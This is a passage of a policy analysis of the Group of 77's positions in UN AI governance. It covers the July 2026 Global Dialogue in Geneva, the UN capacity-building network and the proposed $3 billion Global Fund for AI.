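Sessions on the subjects the Group cared about most ran in parallel. On Monday afternoon, the discussion of AI's opportunities and social effects coincided with the one on capacity-building and access. The Group had delivered a joint statement on these two themes in May. A country with one delegate in Geneva had to choose between them, and on Tuesday morning it had to choose between the sessions on safety and human rights.

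Speaking time was also short. The co-chairs later counted 163 national delegations, and if all of them had spoken in the government segment, each would have had less than 80 seconds. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the second day's plenary, shows the co-chairs resuming Monday's unfinished list of speakers on Tuesday afternoon. Small members can still rely on the Group's joint statements, but their particular concerns may then go unheard.

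Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reported that the co-chairs invited both governments and stakeholders to volunteer to chair the thematic discussions. The United Nations planned for one government and one stakeholder to chair each discussion, which was nearly the opposite of the two-track plan.

### The subjects the Group wanted to add

The Group accepted the co-chairs' four themes in April but found several subjects missing. It asked for more on financing, including the proposed Global Fund for AI, and on uses of AI in farming, education and health. It also wanted the Dialogue to consider four subjects that are harder to fit under the heading of development aid:

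- **Environment:** the energy and water that data centres use, and the mining of critical minerals, often in the global South.
- **Labour:** the effect of AI on jobs.
- **Unilateral coercive measures:** the UN term for sanctions and similar restrictions that states impose without the Security Council's authority.
- **Company accountability:** the responsibilities of private firms and technology platforms.

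None of the four became the title of a session. Labour fitted under the theme that included AI's economic effects, and the human rights theme included accountability, though not specifically corporate accountability. The environment had no obvious place in the programme, but Guterres raised it. According to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the opening plenary, he called on every major AI company to disclose its carbon, water and land footprint and to power its data centres with renewable energy by 2030. He did not address the Group's point about minerals.

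Sanctions were not on the programme either, and the Group gradually softened its language about them. In May the Group of 77 spoke more broadly of measures that "restrict technology flows", which could include export controls on chips, and asked governments to examine them carefully. Its Geneva statement mentioned neither sanctions nor such restrictions. In its May statement the Group took a firmer line on companies, arguing that voluntary approaches alone could not deal with systemic risks. This argument was awkward to bring to the Dialogue, which cannot bind companies or governments.

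The consultations also showed why the balance between governments and stakeholders matters. Participants sent more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only category to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN's agency for digital technologies. A Dialogue led by governments would therefore probably spend more time on capacity-building, the Group's main priority. The ranking treats governments as a single category, so it does not show how far those inside the Group differed from those outside it.

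### Geneva, 6 and 7 July 2026

The first Dialogue drew delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers, over 1,000 organisations and more than 3,000 participants in all. These figures are from the co-chairs' summary, as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 people and more than 170 countries. The difference may come from counting registrations instead of attendance.

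Even the lower figure is far higher than the Advisory Body's 2024 count, in which only 75 UN member states had joined any of the seven initiatives. More than 80 of the delegations in Geneva must therefore have come from countries that had joined none. But by the co-chairs' count, at least 30 member states sent no delegation, although all 193 were entitled to attend.

Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77, which described AI as "first and foremost, a development issue" and set out four priorities. The group wanted capacity-building to become a permanent part of international cooperation, with support for universities, regulators and research centres instead of isolated training courses. It asked governments to put voluntary financing into operation. It wanted the Dialogue to connect policy discussion with practical help by arranging partnerships, technical cooperation and access to the UN's expertise.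 Finally, it called for the Scientific Panel, the Dialogue and the UN's agencies to work more closely together.

The Group still insisted that member states remain central, but it no longer asked for separate tracks or for governments to set standards at the Dialogue. It now proposed to judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gained access to knowledge, infrastructure, finance, technology and partners. This role was more modest than the one it had sought in March 2025, and partly different. Matching countries with UN expertise resembles the coordination work that the Group feared at the time would diminish the Dialogue. The shift may reflect what the resolution allows as much as a change of mind.

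López made a similar point as co-chair, telling delegates that effective participation required skills, infrastructure and financing as well as a place in the discussions. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, likewise called for financing and measurable progress.

Some members were meanwhile joining forums with a very different structure. In June, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. On 2 July, Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission with ITU and the head of the software company Salesforce. The commission includes leaders from Rwanda, Nigeria, Namibia and Togo and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues,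 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. This is consistent with the Group's position that the UN is the most legitimate forum, but members evidently do not expect the UN to meet all their needs.

The United States, which had voted against the Scientific Panel's appointment in February, sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who emphasised AI adoption, economic growth and uses that preserve liberty. The European Union wanted discussions to be based on credible, independent science and warned of a race to the bottom. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, supported the EU's statement and argued that cooperation was essential because AI might develop faster than anyone realised.

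The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs, López and Tammsaar, reported in their summary. The first two, building capacity as well as access and closing divides through investment and cooperation, are close to the Group's statement. The third is human rights, especially protecting children from harm by AI. In the fourth, the co-chairs concluded that no government, company or institution could govern AI alone, and called the UN a "distinctive convening platform" for cooperation with stakeholders. The Group had claimed a larger role for the UN and for governments. Because the co-chairs wrote the summary themselves, it does not bind any delegation.

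### New York, May 2027

The second Dialogue is due to take place alongside the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation. Its co-chairs will have to find out whether governments can turn the areas of convergence into common understandings in time for the Compact's review.

The Dialogue's future after 2027 is less clear because the resolution is ambiguous. It provides for annual meetings without an end date, but it fixes venues only for 2026 and 2027 and lets governments decide during the review whether to continue. Participants in a July 2026 discussion, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, said the Dialogue had a mandate to meet only once more. The Group had opposed a review of the Dialogue from the start, and more than 500 of the written submissions called for the process to continue after Geneva. Some participants in the July discussion saw the Dialogue as the first real chance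 for governments of the global South to influence AI governance, while others found the Geneva meeting abstract and its next steps unclear.

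## Capacity-building and the fund: what was asked for and what exists

A seat at the Global Dialogue is of limited use to a government with no AI specialists and little computing power. The Advisory Body proposed two institutions to help such countries, a capacity development network and a Global Fund for AI. The Group wanted more help, on better terms. By late 2026 a version of the network had started work, while the fund still appeared to be a proposal with a target of $3 billion.

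### What the network and the fund would do

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence thought that countries needed talent, computing power and data together, since each is of little use without the others. The network it proposed would link training and research centres affiliated with the UN, ideally with at least one or two in each region. Researchers and entrepreneurs could use the centres' computers and data, and test systems in controlled settings called "sandboxes". The centres would also teach officials how to govern AI, run online courses and place promising people in universities or technology companies. One centre might host a computing cluster for the others while another led a particular kind of training.

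The fund would pay for much of the capacity-building. The Advisory Body wanted it to support shared computing for small and medium-sized models, such as one for training farmers in their own language. Users of the shared computing would pay reasonable fees towards its running costs. The fund would also support safety-testing tools, a library of open models, and data sets that no company has a commercial reason to compile. Governments, companies and foundations could give money or in-kind support such as computing time or training programmes. The fund's board would include governments, companies, philanthropists, civil society and UN agencies.

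The Advisory Body called the fund "relatively modest" and gave no figure for it. It wanted to "put a floor under the AI divide" and said it could not promise computing power that even the richest countries and companies struggle to obtain. It knew of one company in the global South that had spent $70 million on a three-month training run for a language model.

In August 2024 it also had about 70 experts rate 13 barriers to the use of AI in poorer countries. Weak technological infrastructure ranked first, access to computing power second, and the lack of international governance and standards last. The sample was small, but the result supports the Group's view that developing countries need practical help at least as much as rules.

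### The Group's larger demands

Since 2023, the Group had been asking for technology transfer on favourable terms and preferential access to technology. It also wanted money from developed countries. In their declaration of 24 September 2025, the Group's foreign ministers said that "further support is needed from developed countries", especially technology transfer, capacity-building and financing.

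The Advisory Body partly supported this position when it wrote that advanced economies had "both the capability and duty" to help. But it proposed no obligation to contribute, and a donor could stop giving. Under its plan, a researcher in a poor country could use computers or models below the market price, but the country would not necessarily acquire the equipment or the right to reproduce the technology.

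These differences reflect different aims. The Advisory Body wanted every country to have a minimum capacity, whereas the Group spoke in 2025 of "technological autonomy", which requires much more. A country that runs its public services on borrowed computing power depends on the lender. But chips go out of date quickly and can sit idle, so a shared cluster may serve several small countries better than a separate one in each.

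China had meanwhile obtained a General Assembly resolution on the subject. The Assembly adopted *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) in July of that year as resolution 78/311. The draft's 28 sponsors included China and the three countries that chaired the Group from 2023 to 2025, Cuba, Uganda and Iraq. The Assembly resolved to close AI divides and encouraged developed countries, along with "those developing countries in a position to do so", to offer more training, joint research and technical assistance. It also said it looked forward to the Advisory Body's final report.

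The resolution was weaker than the Group's position. It provided for technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", the wording developed countries prefer. It created no fund, and the follow-up report that the Assembly requested had to be paid for from existing resources.

The Group's ministers nevertheless welcomed the resolution by name that September, probably because it gave their main priority its own Assembly text. The resolution also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, which members could cite against restrictions on technology exports. China also benefited from the phrase about developing countries "in a position to do so", which allowed it to act as a donor without accepting the responsibilities of a developed country.

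### From a fund to "financing options"

The Compact's negotiators considered a fund before the Advisory Body published its recommendation. The second revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 26 June, would have asked the Secretary-General to establish one and report on progress within 12 months. The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), which followed 15 days later, dropped the fund. The adopted wording, reproduced in the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, mentions the idea again but includes no commitment to carry it out.

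| | Second revision, 26 June 2024 | Third revision, 11 July 2024 | Adopted text, 22 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task for the Secretary-General | Establish a fund | Develop "innovative financing options" | Develop "innovative voluntary financing options" |
| Investment sought | Public and private | Particularly private and philanthropic | Particularly private and philanthropic |
| Global fund | Named as the goal | Not mentioned | Advisory Body's recommendations to be taken into account |

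The third revision also replaced support for developing countries' "AI talent, data and compute capacities" with support for their "AI capacities". Both changes made the text less demanding for donors, although the drafts do not show which governments asked for them. Dropping the word "public" went directly against the Group's wish for money from developed countries' governments.

Guterres presented his options in July 2025 in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025). He sorted countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" at tier 0 to "AI developers" at tier 4. Countries at the bottom lack reliable electricity and connectivity, have few experts and attract almost no private investment. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN member states and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

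He suggested that a Global Fund for AI start with $1 billion to $3 billion. This would move a first group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years by giving them a basic level of skills, computing power, data and models, and a national strategy. If the fund divided the money equally among the 92 member states that the UN classes as vulnerable, each would receive about $11 million to $33 million. That could pay to train people and build a modest computing centre, but even the higher figure is less than half the cost of the model training run that the Advisory Body described.

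Grants from governments and foundations would provide most of the money. Guterres also looked for sources that would not depend on aid budgets. Large technology platforms could donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion a year this way would require between $2 trillion and $10 trillion of transactions annually. Creditors could cancel some of a country's debt if it invested an equivalent amount in AI. Donors could also make binding pledges over many years, and a treasury manager would sell bonds against those pledges to raise money at once. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, nearly doubled its funding in its first five years of using such bonds.

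A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and other participants, including representatives of the countries receiving help, would guide the fund. Independent technical panels would assess proposals, and the fund could release money in stages as countries met their targets. Guterres also proposed a forum where donors could coordinate their projects, and a service to match offers of computing time, training or data with countries that needed them. The fund could be temporary, with an exit strategy, whereas the Group wanted capacity-building to be permanent.

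### The Group's response

In September 2025, Deputy Secretary-General Amina Mohammed delivered Guterres's speech, *Secretary-General's remarks to the G77 Foreign Ministers' Meeting*. In it, he thanked the Group for its leadership in the AI talks and mentioned the financing options. The next day the Group of 77 welcomed his report as "an important contribution to discussions". It asked for "affordable and sustainable financing" and technology transfer, but did not endorse the fund, the sum or any of the options. The Group also left the word "voluntary" out of the title when it cited the report. This may have been an abbreviation, but it suited a bloc that would prefer firmer commitments.

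In February 2026 Guterres told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that "our target is $3 billion", the top of his range (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). He described this as less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue.

By April the Group of 77 was worried that governments would overlook the proposed fund. It told the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue that the fund appeared to be missing from their draft programme and suggested discussing it under capacity-building. It also asked whether governments and companies would have a chance in Geneva to arrange partnerships or pledges.

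In July the Group of 77 called on governments to put the "innovative voluntary financing options" into operation, this time including the word "voluntary". It wanted the money to build infrastructure, skills and institutions. The request was more practical than its earlier demands, and the Group accepted, at least for this purpose, that nobody would have to contribute. It still mentioned technology transfer in the same statement.

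### Money and centres by late 2026

The fund has no publicly known contributors. Guterres named none in New Delhi, and in July the Group was still asking for the fund to be started. The United Nations page tracking the Compact's promise on finance lists one milestone, the submission of the Secretary-General's report, and marks it as completed. Governments had asked Guterres only for options in the Compact, so the report fulfilled their request.

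Money for AI in developing countries is also coming from elsewhere. In February 2026 the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched an "AI 10 Billion Initiative" at a forum in Nairobi. According to UNDP (2026), officials from the two organisations met in Abidjan in October to move it "from launch to delivery". The initiative is separate from the proposed global fund and covers only Africa.

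The network has made more progress, largely because two members of the Group took it up. Guterres had invited governments to create AI centres and offer them to a UN-supported network. Saudi Arabia and Kenya then gathered support for it at an event during the General Assembly, as reported in Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event*. The Saudi newspaper Okaz names the founding partners as Kenya, the Saudi data and AI authority, and a research centre in Riyadh under UNESCO's auspices. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) traces the idea to the Advisory Body's recommendation.

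The Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026, the day before the Global Dialogue. Its members are mainly universities, research centres and civil society organisations from more than 20 countries in Africa, Asia, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, according to HIIG (2026), a Berlin research institute that joined after the German foreign ministry nominated it. China's representative, Shen Jian, welcomed the launch and supported AI governance within the UN, as reported in the Hunan government's *China Attends Launch of Global AI Capacity Development Network* (2026).

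This comes close to the Advisory Body's plan in membership and geographical range. It is less clear how much the centres will share. They can exchange teaching materials and experience cheaply, but someone has to pay for researchers from other countries to use their computers, and the Advisory Body had expected the fund to do so.

In November 2026 the Scientific Panel published a brief on what countries need to benefit from AI. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the experts found that countries can benefit without building the most advanced models, and that applications for specific tasks had already brought documented gains in health and agriculture. But access alone is not enough. AI systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and users can bypass safety protections more easily in some of them. The findings strengthen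 the Group's case for lasting support to universities and regulators, which could test systems in local languages. They also suggest that a fund of the proposed size could do useful work without buying the largest computers.

### Objections to the fund

A voluntary fund may not provide the steady income that countries need to train staff and maintain equipment. Guterres's best answer was the bond scheme, because donors would choose whether to join but could not easily withdraw. He also pointed to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. Its record shows that pooled funds can last, although donors may find it harder to refuse money for medicine than for computing.

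Donors may also be unwilling to start giving. The United Nations acknowledged that governments were under growing fiscal pressure, but argued that investment in AI would create new markets and should not count as charity. Companies that hope to sell to those markets may accept this argument, but they might prefer to invest on their own terms. Many of the richest potential donors are American companies, and the US government has already accused the UN of overreach on AI. Another weakness is that the proposed contribution from technology platforms would be voluntary. Guterres compared it to an airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, but governments required passengers to pay that charge.

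Regional banks and UN agencies already finance AI projects, so some may question the need for another UN fund. Guterres warned of duplicated administration and competition between funds, but argued that existing schemes leave gaps. African leaders announced a $60 billion AI fund in 2025, but even if it reached every country on the continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might receive nothing from recent international or regional schemes. The Advisory Body also found that the UN's existing Joint SDG Fund had little AI expertise and did not always give money directly to governments. These are good reasons to help the countries that other donors miss, but they do not quite show that a new institution is necessary, since donors could enlarge an existing fund and change its rules.

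### Different interests within the Group

The fund would not help all members of the Group equally. Guterres wanted to start with countries at tiers 0 and 1, most of which are probably among the 92 vulnerable states. At least 42 of the Group's 134 members are outside that category. A middle-income country with its own data centres may care more about getting advanced chips or selling AI services than about a fund for countries new to AI.

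China's position is even more unusual. In a joint statement to the Geneva meeting, two networks of civil society organisations from the global South, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, objected that "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations dominate global AI systems" and control more than 90 per cent of AI data centre capacity, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. The Scientific Panel found a similar share, but it counted machines by location rather than ownership.

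Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, cites an analysis by the research organisation RAND, which found that American language models received about 93 per cent of visits to the main platforms in August 2025 and Chinese models about 6 per cent. Lean also contrasts American deregulation with China's stated aim of sharing the benefits of AI among all countries. A government that wants an alternative to American suppliers may therefore see China as an ally, even if it would then depend on Chinese suppliers instead.

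When the Group complained in Geneva about the concentration of AI, it did not name the two leading AI powers, one of which is China. This omission helped to keep the bloc together. The civil society groups could be more direct, and asked for a publicly owned computing facility that researchers in developing countries could use. They also wanted AI to be covered by the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which developed countries have heavier duties than developing ones. The Group's ministers had reaffirmed this principle for sustainable development in 2025. If governments applied it to AI using the traditional division between developed and developing countries, China would have the lighter duties despite being a leading AI power.

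### Data, standards and the UN office

The Group has shown more interest in the data framework proposed by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence than in its standards exchange. The proposed framework would create no new rights over data. In 2024 the Group had asked for a framework that also shared the economic benefits, and in July 2026 it proposed further work on "Data for Development", including a larger role for developing countries in the data economy. In the third revision of the Compact, negotiators gave the subject to a working group under the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development and allowed it to consider benefit-sharing. The Group did not mention the standards exchange in Geneva, although ITU made it a theme of its 2026 summit, according to ITU's *AI for Good Member States Briefing 2026* (2026). The Group did thank the UN's new Office for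 Digital and Emerging Technologies for helping to prepare the Dialogue, and credited it and UN agencies with improving coordination and giving governments practical support. The office does much of the work the Advisory Body had planned for an AI office, but also covers other digital technologies.
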